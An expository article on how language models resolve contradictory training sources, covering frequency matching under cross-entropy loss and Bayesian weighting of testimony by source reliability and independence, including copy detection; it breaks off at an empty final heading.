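# How language models resolve conflicting sources learned during training

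## How contradictory texts are absorbed into one model

Large language models learn to predict text from a very large collection of documents, many of them from the web, and these documents disagree with one another. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025), a survey of the problem, cites a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google return conflicting evidence. Some documents are simply wrong, and others are out of date. An old page and a new page may name different chief executives for the same company, though both were right when written. Other conflicts are only apparent, as when one page calls George Washington a president and another calls him a jazz trombonist, because two men had that name.

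Training a language model merges contradictory documents into one set of numbers, the model's weights, without recording which document supplied what. A search engine, by contrast, keeps the documents separate and shows the reader where each one came from. When someone asks the model after training about a question on which the documents disagreed, it still has to produce an answer, and that answer depends first on the quantity that training minimises.

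### What the training loss rewards

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model takes the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a little more probability. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 (in natural logarithms) and 0.01 costs 4.6. The average penalty over the training text is the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it for whole texts:

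$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes pretraining as an attempt to learn $p$, the distribution of the training texts. The model gives each text $x$ drawn from $p$ a probability $\hat p(x)$.

Suppose four documents are identical up to the answer to a question. The answer is A in one document and B in the other three. If the model assigns probability $q$ to A and $1-q$ to B, its average loss on the answer is $-\tfrac14 \log q - \tfrac34 \log(1-q)$.

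| Probability of A | Probability of B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 1.16 |
| 25% | 75% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.75 |

The loss is lowest when the probability $q$ that the model gives A is 25%, the share of documents that say A. During training, the A document pushes the model's score for A up by an amount proportional to $1-q$, and each of the three B documents pushes it down by an amount proportional to $q$. These pushes balance when $1-q = 3q$, which gives $q = \tfrac14$. With any number of answers, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer the probability with which it appeared in the training text, a behaviour usually called frequency matching. This is because the loss equals a fixed amount that comes from the disagreement in the data, plus a term that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's frequencies, and that term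 is zero only when the two match.

The answer a user gets from a frequency-matching model depends on how the software picks from those probabilities. If it samples in proportion to them, the user gets A one time in four. If it always picks the likeliest answer, the user gets B every time, with no sign that a quarter of the documents supported A.

The training loss does not depend on whether a statement is true. If A is correct but only 25% of the relevant training texts support it and the rest support B, a model that gives A a probability of 90% has the better answer but about three times the loss of a model that gives A 25%. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, calls this "an objective that carries no prior toward truth". Kalai and colleagues list factual errors in large training collections among the ordinary causes of false output, because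 a model fitted to those collections may reproduce the errors.

Models get so much right partly because errors are divided among different wrong answers. Suppose half the documents answer a question correctly and the other half make N different, equally common mistakes. Krestnikov points out that a frequency-matching model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.5/N, so the correct answer is more likely than any single wrong one when N is 2 or more. Because this advantage comes from the division of errors and not from a preference for truth, Krestnikov compares the correct answer's probability with the summed probability of all the false ones. If every wrong document repeats the same mistake, that mistake is as likely as the correct answer.

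Frequency matching is the optimum, but real training only approaches it. Kalai and colleagues note that a model would need a prohibitive amount of data to reproduce the training distribution exactly, and they derive a weaker result for real models. If a model gave too much total probability to the texts it places above some threshold, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would lower the loss, so training that has settled at a minimum should leave no such error. This argument constrains averages over many texts, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has the right odds on one obscure question that four web pages discussed.

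### Guessing where a text came from

The four documents in the example were identical up to the answer, but real documents always differ, and the model's prediction depends on all the earlier text. Suppose the A document reads like a journal article and the three B documents read like forum posts. A model that detects the difference can give A a probability of nearly 100% after academic prose and B nearly 100% after forum prose, which reduces its loss on the answer from 0.56 to nearly zero. The model is still matching frequencies, but separately for each kind of text.

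A source mark, such as a web address or a newspaper's name at the head of a document, would make it easy to sort texts by origin. Ordinary pretraining text often has none, so the model must infer origin from style and content. The 2025 paper *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* calculates how much this inference can lower the loss in a toy setting, where truthful texts always give the right answer and the rest give a random one of the possible answers. If half the texts are truthful and there are four possible answers, its formulas give a lowest achievable loss of 1.07 for a model that cannot tell the two kinds apart, and 0.69 for a model that can and has memorised the right answers.

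The loss therefore rewards a model for registering whether a text is reliable, but it also rewards the model for continuing the text in kind, and after a page full of errors the low-loss continuation may well be another error. Studies cited in Krestnikov's review of earlier work are consistent with this. In some, a model's truthfulness depends on the "personas", or types of author, in its pretraining text, and in one, models with conflicting knowledge rely on formality and surface quality. A short, neutral question from a user contains few such cues, so the answer mixes what different kinds of author would have written. A Bayesian reasoner would instead use these cues to work out who is right, weighing each report by the source's reliability and independence.

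### Memory, context and three kinds of conflict

Text can reach a model's answer through training or through the prompt. Parametric memory is what a model can recall from its trained weights, with nothing supplied in the prompt. Context is the text in the prompt that the model reads while answering, including the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, a pasted document, or pages from a web search. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) likewise distinguishes what the weights hold from what a system retrieves. The standard division of contradictions has three kinds: those between parametric memory and context, those within context, and those within parametric memory. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) summarises this division, and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) still uses it.

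A context-memory conflict is a contradiction between the prompt and parametric memory. Liu and Roth give the example of a model that recalls Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services while a page in the prompt names Matt Garman, who took over in June 2024. The prompt is right in this case, but if the page were a forgery, the model would face much the same conflict and its memory would be more reliable.

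An inter-context conflict is a disagreement between passages in the prompt. For example, someone planning a trip might paste in two web pages, one listing a museum's closing time as five o'clock and the other as six. The model may have learned nothing in training that helps it decide between them.

An intra-memory conflict is a contradiction between facts stored in the same model's weights, usually because its training texts disagreed. For example, if one local history says a bridge opened in 1931 and another says 1932, a model trained on both might answer 1931 when asked when the bridge opened, but calculate from 1932 when asked how old it is. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) found numerous studies of context-memory conflict, in which the prompt contradicts the weights, but only two notable earlier studies of intra-memory conflict.

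Researchers usually detect intra-memory conflict by checking whether a model gives different answers to questions with the same meaning, but inconsistent answers can have other causes. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. The model had too little information and guessed, which can happen even when no training documents disagree. Attributing inconsistent answers to contradictory sources requires knowing what the training text said, and outsiders don't know this for most commercial models.

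Not every contradiction has one correct side. Augenstein distinguishes static facts, which have one answer, from temporal facts, which change, and disputable facts, which depend on viewpoint. An old document and a new one can both be accurate about a temporal fact, and the right response depends on the date the user has in mind.

### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and contradictory material can enter at any of them.

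Pretraining is by far the largest stage of training, and most of what the model knows comes from it. In this stage, the model is trained to predict the next token across a huge, general collection of text. The resulting base model continues documents fluently but has not been specifically trained to answer questions.

Continued pretraining is further next-token training of an already trained model on new text. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes it as a way to learn the patterns of a new collection. Developers also use the term mid-training for a late phase of training on selected material. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports such a phase for the K2-Horizon family of open models, using the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated data. Because the loss is unchanged, training still pushes the model to match frequencies, but now those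 of the new text.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of example prompts with good responses. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), it shapes how the model responds more than it adds capability.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of training on a fixed target text. A scoring procedure gives each response a reward, and training raises the expected reward. The reward may reflect human preferences or the result of an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

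This last stage breaks the link between the model's answers and the frequencies in its training text. Suppose a model faces many questions with two possible answers, gives one answer a probability of 75% each time, and is right about that answer three times in four. If it answers in proportion to its probabilities, it is right 62.5% of the time. If it always gives the more probable answer, it is right 75% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the model to assert the more probable answer every time. Unlike the pretraining loss, this reward can also favour a true minority answer over a popular falsehood, provided that the scoring procedure marks the true answer as correct. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that further training of the base model reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. They also reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, a 2023 model, whose probabilities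 on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards.

### What "believes" means in an experiment

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in the sense that people do. Experiments on conflicting sources mostly use a measurable substitute for belief, and "the model believes B" can mean at least three things.

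Saying that a model favors answer B over answer A can mean that it gives B more probability, that it writes B when asked, or that it keeps to B when the question is rephrased. To measure the first, the experimenter supplies the question and each candidate answer, then multiplies together the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *MILLSTONE* combines the other two. Triedman and Shmatikov repeatedly asked models about contentious issues in six neutral wordings and recorded the share of answers on each side. With no arguments in the prompt, at least 95% of the answers took the same side in 222 of 575 pairings of a model with an issue.

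These measures can disagree about the same model and the same fact, for reasons that are mostly mundane:

- A written answer hides the margin. Odds of 51 to 49 and odds of 99 to 1 yield the same answer from a model that always takes the likeliest one.
- Probability spreads over wordings. "NYC" and "New York City" are one answer and two strings, and longer strings tend to get less probability because they multiply more factors.
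- Models write one token at a time. Suppose "Paris" has 40%, "New York" 30% and "New Delhi" 30%. Software that takes the likeliest token at each step starts with "New", at 60%, and can no longer reach the likeliest answer.
- A probability test compares only the answers that the experimenter thought of. Left to write freely, the model may produce something else.

The discrepancies are large enough to change results. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) adapted three tests of whether models use a person's correct pronouns so that each could be run either by comparing probabilities or by letting the model write. Across six models, the two methods conflicted on 20.2% of instances. Rewording a question can also change the answer. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models answered multiple-choice questions in the original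 wording and five paraphrases, and on average 15–30% of questions drew two or more different answers. Models also sometimes reject their own answers when asked to judge them, an inconsistency that *RankAlign* (2025) aims to reduce.

A model's internal activity can also identify a correct answer that the model fails to write. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether an answer was correct. They tested three small open-weight models on about 1,700 questions and drew 1,000 answers to each. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never wrote it in 1,000 tries. An experiment that counts written answers would score those facts as unknown.

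For this reason, some philosophers ask for more than one test before attributing belief to a model. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, which a single verbal report can't establish. Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured coherence in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave models 500 cases in each of three fields (kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social-science experiments) and asked for 16 different judgments or decisions on every case. Then they checked whether one inferred number per case, a degree of belief, could predict responses that they had held back. It ranked those responses correctly about 80–95% of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. This should make studies of recent models easier to compare, but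 the cases supplied their evidence in the prompt, so they did not test facts that a model had learned from contradictory documents.

Under frequency matching, a claim supported by three documents and contradicted by one gets a probability of 75%, and so does a claim supported by three thousand and contradicted by one thousand. Even when measured well, that probability doesn't show how far one new document would move it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures a belief's probability and stability separately, and finds that the probability only partly predicts how well the belief holds up when the model takes other propositions as given.

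## How testimony should be weighed by reliability and independence

Frequency matching depends only on the proportion of documents on each side, but someone trying to find out the truth would also consider how many documents there are and where they came from. If every document came from a separate observer who is right 60% of the time, a 3–1 split would make the majority answer about 69% likely, while a split of 3,000 to 1,000 would make it practically certain. But if all 3,000 documents reprinted one observer's note, together they would deserve no more weight than that note. Judging how well a model handles contradictory sources therefore requires a rule for what the sources jointly support. Probability theory supplies one, which takes into account how reliable the sources are and how independent they are of one another.

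### The rule for two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and nothing favours either one beforehand. A source with reliability $r$ reports A. If A is true, the probability of this report is $r$. If B is true, the source has made a mistake, which has probability $1-r$. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two numbers:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{report})}{P(B \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{r}{1-r}$$

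The last factor is the report's likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the report is if A is true than if B is. A reliability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9, and a reliability of 0.6 gives 1.5. At 0.5 the ratio is 1, so the report doesn't favor either answer. Below 0.5, the report is evidence against the answer it gives.

When sources are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, because the probability of all the reports given the truth is the product of their separate probabilities. One source with reliability 0.9 might report A while several sources with reliability 0.6 report B.

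| Sources reporting B | Weight for A | Weight for B | Bayesian probability of A | Vote count | Probability of A under frequency matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 9 | 3.4 | 73% | B wins 3–1 | 25% |
| Six, independent | 9 | 11.4 | 44% | B wins 6–1 | 14% |
| Six copies of one report | 9 | 1.5 | 86% | B wins 6–1 | 14% |

The strong source outweighs three weak ones, because their combined likelihood ratio is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, against 9 for the strong source. Five weak sources reach only 7.6, but a sixth raises the ratio to 11.4 and makes B more likely. If the six are copies of one report, they count as one source and A is much more likely. Of these cases, vote counting picks the likelier answer only when there are six independent sources. Frequency matching favours B in every case, and with six independent sources it gives B 86% instead of the correct 56%.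 Both methods use only the number of documents, so neither can distinguish six observers from one observer reprinted six times.

Vote counting picks the best answer when sources are independent, equally reliable, and right more often than wrong. Frequency matching, which sets the odds to the ratio of the two counts, can still misstate the confidence, because the Bayesian odds depend on the difference between the counts. With a 3–1 split, the two methods give the same odds only if each source is right about 63% of the time.

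The reader's prior belief is one more factor in the calculation. A reader who started at 4 to 1 for B and then read a report of A from the source with 0.9 reliability should end at 9 to 4 for A. A Bayesian gives the starting odds a weight of 1, but Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured a lower weight in every language model they tested.

### More ways to be wrong

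Many factual questions have more than two candidate answers. Suppose a bridge could have opened in any of eleven years, so that there are ten ways to get the date wrong. If a source's errors fall evenly over $n$ wrong answers, the source gives any particular wrong answer with probability $(1-r)/n$, and the likelihood ratio becomes

$$\frac{nr}{1-r}$$

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes a way to merge contradictory databases. It weights each source by how many times more likely the source is to report an answer if that answer is true than if it is false. If the databases disagree about a year, and there are ten equally likely wrong answers, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 90 and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 15. When two independent 60% sources agree, their weights multiply to 225, which beats the 90%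 source. After allowing for the nine years that no source reported, their answer has a probability of 69% and the 90% source's answer 28%. With only one possible wrong answer, the 90% source would win by 9 to 2.25.

Agreement is strong evidence here because careless people seldom make the same mistake by chance. Each weak source is wrong 40% of the time but names any given wrong year only 4% of the time, so both name that year 0.16% of the time. Krestnikov argues that a frequency-matching model has an advantage for the same reason, since correct answers agree while mistakes are divided among different answers.

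Errors often don't scatter evenly. Dong and colleagues point out that an out-of-date value, or one close to the truth, may turn up more often than other wrong values. Kawada and Kellis write the weight of a report in a form that allows for this. If a source reports $v$ and the truth is some other answer $y$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r} - \log \nu(v \mid y)$$

where $\nu(v \mid y)$ is the probability that the source, when it errs, errs by giving $v$. With even errors $\nu$ is $1/n$, and the second term adds $\log n$, the bonus for having many ways to be wrong. If everyone who errs gives the same wrong answer, $\nu$ is 1 and the bonus is gone. A weak source that repeats a known popular misconception is back to a ratio of 1.5.

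Usually the reader doesn't know which wrong answer is the popular one. Suppose the weak sources that get the bridge's date wrong all repeat the same wrong year, which could be any of the ten. The first report is still worth 15. The second is worth 1.5, because if the first source was wrong, another mistaken source would give the same year. Two weak sources now reach only 22.5, less than the 90 on the other side. The weak side needs six sources to win, as it did when there were two possible answers.

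### What a second source adds

Copying also makes sources share errors, and this happens often on the web. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines. A reader who found either story on twenty sites may have been seeing copies of a single mistake.

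The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when a second opinion adds anything. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers two people, X and Y, who both believe a hypothesis $H$. The combined likelihood ratio splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(X \text{ believes } H \mid H)}{P(X \text{ believes } H \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ does, and } H)}{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ does, and not } H)}$$

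The second factor is Y's entire contribution. If Y blindly follows a guru, X, then Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so the factor is 1. It's also 1 for a follower who agrees 80% of the time regardless of the truth, whom Goldman calls a "non-discriminating reflector". Occasional disagreement therefore doesn't make Y informative unless Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Goldman says this can happen if Y saw the event or ran the experiment separately, or if Y listened to X's reasons and looked for flaws that X had missed.

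Real sources often fall between copying and independence. Suppose each of the last five weak sources copies the first half the time and otherwise reports independently. Each then agrees with the first with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the first is right, and repeats its error with probability 0.7 if it is wrong. Each extra report therefore multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, instead of 1.5. Together the six sources multiply the odds by about 2.9, far closer to the 1.5 of pure copies than to the 11.4 of independent sources, so the strong source outweighs them.

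Repetition can lose most of its value when reports are moderately correlated. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates an exact benchmark for language models using three agreeing reports derived from one source, each with a reliability of 0.65. The paper measures dependence as the correlation between whether one report is correct and whether another is.

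| Correlation | Worth in independent reports | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 |

Shao and colleagues cite a formula that Clemen and Winkler derived for numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with a common correlation $\rho$: $k$ sources are worth $k/[1+(k-1)\rho]$ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, three reports are worth about 1.9 independent ones, so the second and third have lost more than half of their combined value. As $k$ grows, the total approaches but never exceeds $1/\rho$. A thousand sources with a correlation of 0.1 are therefore worth fewer than ten independent ones.

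Sources can be dependent even if they have had no contact with each other. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), imagines people who judge the sex of chickens by eye. Dawn uses a method based on how the bird moves its head, and millions of others use one based on its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When Dawn judges a bird female and the millions judge it male, the two answers are equally credible, even if each of the millions discovered the strut method alone. Barnett concludes that two people's opinions count as one if someone who knows the first could have been certain of the second in advance. Web pages whose authors all converted a date with the same faulty formula would be dependent in this sense, even if no author had read another's page.

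Some connections between sources also make their agreement stronger evidence than it would be if the sources were independent. Barnett considers two people who are each right five times in six. An answer from one of them is 83% likely to be right, and an answer they agree on independently is 96% likely to be right. But if their skills complement each other so well that they never both get the same question wrong, any answer they agree on must be right.

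### Whether a follower's agreement can count

Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that philosophers don't need a principle for discounting dependent opinions. Barnett reconstructs her argument with an example of three students taking an exam. Chad copies Beth's answer, and Anna gives a different one. If Chad checked Beth's work first, his agreement is new evidence. If he only made sure that Beth was generally reliable, that is also evidence, since it supports trusting her over Anna. And if he copied without any thought, he isn't Beth's equal as a reasoner, so his opinion deserves little weight for that reason alone. Dependence itself doesn't seem to explain how much weight Chad's opinion deserves in any of these cases.

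Barnett accepts much of this and shows that it fits the principle. Suppose Beth is right five times in six and Chad has a 50% chance of catching and correcting a mistake. Nobody can then predict with certainty that they will agree. Chad always agrees with a correct answer and agrees with a wrong one half the time, so his agreement is twice as likely if Beth is right. This doubles the odds on her answer from 5 to 1 to 10 to 1, raising its probability from 83% to 91%. The probability would have reached 96% if Chad had solved the problem independently. If Chad vetted only Beth's reliability, the evidence comes from his vetting and would be just as informative if he fell ill and missed the exam.

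The chicken example rules out Lackey's explanation of thoughtless copying as a general account. Every user of the strut method is rational, well informed and as accurate as Dawn, so dependence, rather than a failure of reasoning, can explain why a million users add nothing to the first.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, attacks Goldman's conclusion more directly, arguing that the principle behind it is not true in general and giving a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. The terms in Goldman's ratio do cancel for a follower who agrees equally often with truths and falsehoods, so such a follower adds no evidence, but this doesn't establish how many followers are like that. An editor who reprints 90% of the true stories received and 30% of the false ones investigates nothing at first hand, yet each reprinting multiplies the odds that the story is true by 3.

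Finnur Dellsén argued in 2020 that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable, other things being equal. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, identifies a mistake in his proof. Suppose the members of two groups are equally likely to accept a hypothesis, but the members of one group influence one another more and so agree more often overall. Dellsén assumed that both groups agree equally often on true hypotheses, which means that all the extra agreement is on false ones. Wright shows that assuming equal agreement on false hypotheses instead would reverse the result. Two experts who pool their knowledge to rule out alternatives may depend on each other heavily and be more accurate for it. Any discount for dependence therefore has to be based on how the sources influence one another. Unchecked reprinting spreads errors as readily as truths, so the full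 discount applies to it.

### How far a majority can be trusted

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each member of a group votes on a question with two answers, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their votes are independent. Then the larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right, with its accuracy approaching 100%. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11 and 98% in a group of 101.

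Of the theorem's conditions, equal competence is the easiest to violate. If someone who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The Bayesian rule avoids this loss by following the expert, whose ratio of 9 outweighs the other two voters' combined ratio of 2.25.

Independence is harder to secure, even with secret ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another still share evidence, language and methods, all of which correlate their errors. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* makes this argument about courtrooms. If a witness who seems honest lies, every juror hears the same lie, so adding jurors doesn't add evidence.

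The theorem does not hold just because votes are independent given the shared evidence. In some cases that evidence is misleading, and each juror is then more likely to be wrong than right. The encyclopedia describes a later theorem that allows for this. Under its conditions, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling, which is the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth plus half the probability that they point neither way. If the shared evidence misleads on one question in ten and helps on the rest, a majority of a million people will be wrong on about one question in ten.

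An influential individual can further lower the limit on a crowd's accuracy. The encyclopedia mentions a classical model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose the leader and the voters are each right 60% of the time when they judge for themselves. When the leader is wrong, a voter who copies with probability $f$ is right with probability $0.6(1-f)$, which drops below one half once $f$ exceeds one sixth. A very large crowd is then wrong almost every time the leader is, so its accuracy stays at about the leader's 60%.

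Goldman concludes that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another. He argues, for example, that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew roughly how each side forms its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists.

### Whether trust needs evidence first

All these calculations took each source's reliability, $r$, as given. When all the possible answers start out equally likely and only one source reports, the probability that the report is true is $r$. How far to believe a stranger then depends on what $r$ we assign them, and philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what justifies that choice.

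Reductionism about testimony goes back to David Hume, who called reasoning from testimony "even necessary to human life" (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines reductionism as the claim that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Elizabeth Fricker is a modern defender. Reductionists mainly worry about gullibility. Without this requirement, a reader could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger they had no particular reason to doubt.

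Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, held the opposing view that hearers have a right to believe what people tell them unless they have reasons not to. He based this on the claim that people are naturally disposed both to tell the truth and to believe what they hear. C. A. J. Coady defended a version of Reid's view in 1992.

C. A. J. Coady's case against Hume rests partly on a regress. To check that Alice is reliable I may have to ask Bill, and to check Bill I may have to ask Carly. Nobody has the time or equipment to confirm much of history or medicine at first hand. This makes it hard to establish that testimony in general is reliable. Fricker adds that we shouldn't assess testimony as a whole, because friends who accurately report their own taste in music may be unreliable about politics. In Bayesian terms, a source needs a separate $r$ for each topic.

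Fricker's version requires only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, which makes the regress less of a problem. It still has trouble with small children, who learn from their parents before they can check their parents' reliability, so Fricker exempts them. It also has trouble with a traveller who asks a stranger for directions and seems justified in believing the reply. The opposing view also faces a difficult case, which the encyclopedia takes from Lackey. Someone sees aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and to describe tigers eating the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt or believe the notebook, and believing it seems irrational.

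Goldman considers a general right to trust speakers "of no help whatever" when two of them contradict each other, because the hearer can't accept both. If each speaker gets the same default reliability, the two ratios cancel. With more speakers, equal defaults and an assumption of independence turn the Bayesian rule into vote counting, which misjudged two of the three cases in the table. Fricker is therefore right that choosing between sources requires evidence about the particular speaker, though Reid's presumption could still supply the starting value.

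Goldman also suggests that the first evidence might come from early childhood, when a child can check many reports directly because they are about things the child and the speaker can both see, such as a cat or a toy. Even a few checked reports are more useful than they seem, because agreement between speakers can extend that evidence.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann formalised the connection between agreement and reliability in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They model a source as either reliable, meaning it reports the truth, or a randomiser, whose reports are unrelated to the truth. Suppose each of two independent sources has a 50% chance of being reliable, and a randomiser picks evenly among the possible answers. If there are two possible answers and the sources agree, the probability that a given source is reliable rises to 60%. With eleven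 possible answers it rises to 86%, because a randomiser would rarely match the other source by chance. If the second source copied the first, they would agree whether or not the first was reliable, so the probability stays at 50%.

With many questions, agreement can even reveal exact reliabilities. Two independent sources with reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$ agree on a question with two answers when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate $a_{12}$ therefore satisfies

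$$2a_{12}-1 = (2r_1-1)(2r_2-1)$$

Three sources give three such equations, enough to solve for three unknowns. For example, if the sources have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the three pairs will agree 58%, 58% and 52% of the time. Someone who knows only those percentages can calculate the reliabilities, but will also find a second solution, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, in which every source is usually wrong. Ruling out that solution requires either checking a few answers at first hand, as Hume's followers would want, or presuming, as Reid did, that people mostly tell the truth.

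In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard statistical method for cases where several clinicians record the same patient's condition and nobody knows the true one. The method estimates the true conditions from the clinicians' reports, giving more weight to clinicians who seem accurate. It then re-estimates each clinician's accuracy from those results and repeats both steps.

A simplified version shows how this can overturn a majority. Five sources answer ten questions with two possible answers each. Two sources are careful and three are careless. On each of the first nine questions, both careful sources are right and exactly one careless source is wrong. Each careless source makes three of these nine mistakes. On the tenth question, all three careless sources happen to be wrong.

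In the first round every source has one vote. The majority is right on nine questions and wrong on the tenth. Judged against these provisional answers, each careful source has 9 matches and 1 miss, and each careless source has 7 matches and 3 misses. Now give each source a likelihood ratio of matches plus one over misses plus one. The careful sources get 10/2 = 5 and the careless ones get 8/4 = 2. (The added ones prevent a perfect score from producing an infinite weight, a danger that Dong and colleagues also warn about.)

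In the second round, the careful pair has a weight of 5 × 5 = 25 on the tenth question and the careless trio has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the answer flips to the correct one. Rescoring the sources against the corrected answers raises the careful sources' ratio to 11 and lowers the careless ones' to 1.4, so the next round would favour the correct answer by about 44 to 1. This works without an answer key because the careless sources' scattered errors on the other questions showed that they were less reliable.

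*Knowledge-Based Trust*, a 2015 paper by Dong and colleagues at Google, applied the idea to the web. They estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million web pages from 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from them. Because the software sometimes misread a page, their model had to separate extraction errors from errors on the page itself.

### Detecting copies

Methods that assume independence badly misestimate reliability when some sources are copies. Suppose that, of the three sources with reliabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the third copies the second. The first source then agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while the second and third agree 100% of the time. The same equations give the second and third sources a reliability of 1 and the first, which is the most reliable, a reliability of 0.58.

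Dong and colleagues (2009) use shared mistakes to detect copying between sources. Independent sources seldom give the same false answer, so a shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than a shared true answer, which accurate sources would often give anyway. Suppose sources err 20% of the time, there are ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. By their formulas, each shared false answer multiplies the odds that two sources are dependent by about 40, each shared true answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

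Finding the copiers depends on knowing which values are false, and vice versa, so Dong and colleagues estimate both in alternating rounds. In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. The first source is right about all five scientists, and the fourth and fifth sources copied the third, with some changes.

| Researcher | True employer | Sources that gave it | False answers (and their sources) |
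|---|---|---|---|
| Halevy | Google | 1 and 2 | UW (3, 4 and 5) |
| Carey | UCI | 1 | AT&T (2), BEA (3, 4 and 5) |
| Dewitt | MSR | 1 and 2 | UWisc (3, 4 and 5) |
| Stonebraker | MIT | 1, 3 and 4 | Berkeley (2), MS (5) |
| Bernstein | MSR | All five | None |

A plain vote gives the wrong answer for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. The full method starts by assigning every source an accuracy of 0.8. In the first round, it calculates a probability of 0.99 that any two of sources 3, 4 and 5 are dependent, and it discounts their votes heavily. The discount is just enough to correct the answer for Halevy, where Google leads UW by 2.1 to 2.0 on the method's logarithmic scale. The method also calculates a probability of 0.87 that sources 1 and 2 are dependent, because they share three values.

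Under the second round's provisional answers, sources 1 and 2 share only true values, so the estimated probability of copying between them falls to about 0.22. Google's lead over UW grows, with scores of 2.74 and 2.12. The answer for Carey takes longer to correct because sources 1 and 2 disagree with each other as well as with the copied answer, BEA. As source 1's estimated accuracy rises, its answer, UCI, gains weight and overtakes BEA by the fourth round. After eleven rounds, the sources' estimated accuracies are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, close to their true shares of correct answers of 100%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%.

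This works only if the method discounts possible copies from the first round. Dong and colleagues warn that otherwise a much-copied source can win the first vote. The method then treats that source's errors as true, so the source and its copiers appear to share only true values, and no shared errors remain to reveal the copying.

### When the majority is coordinated

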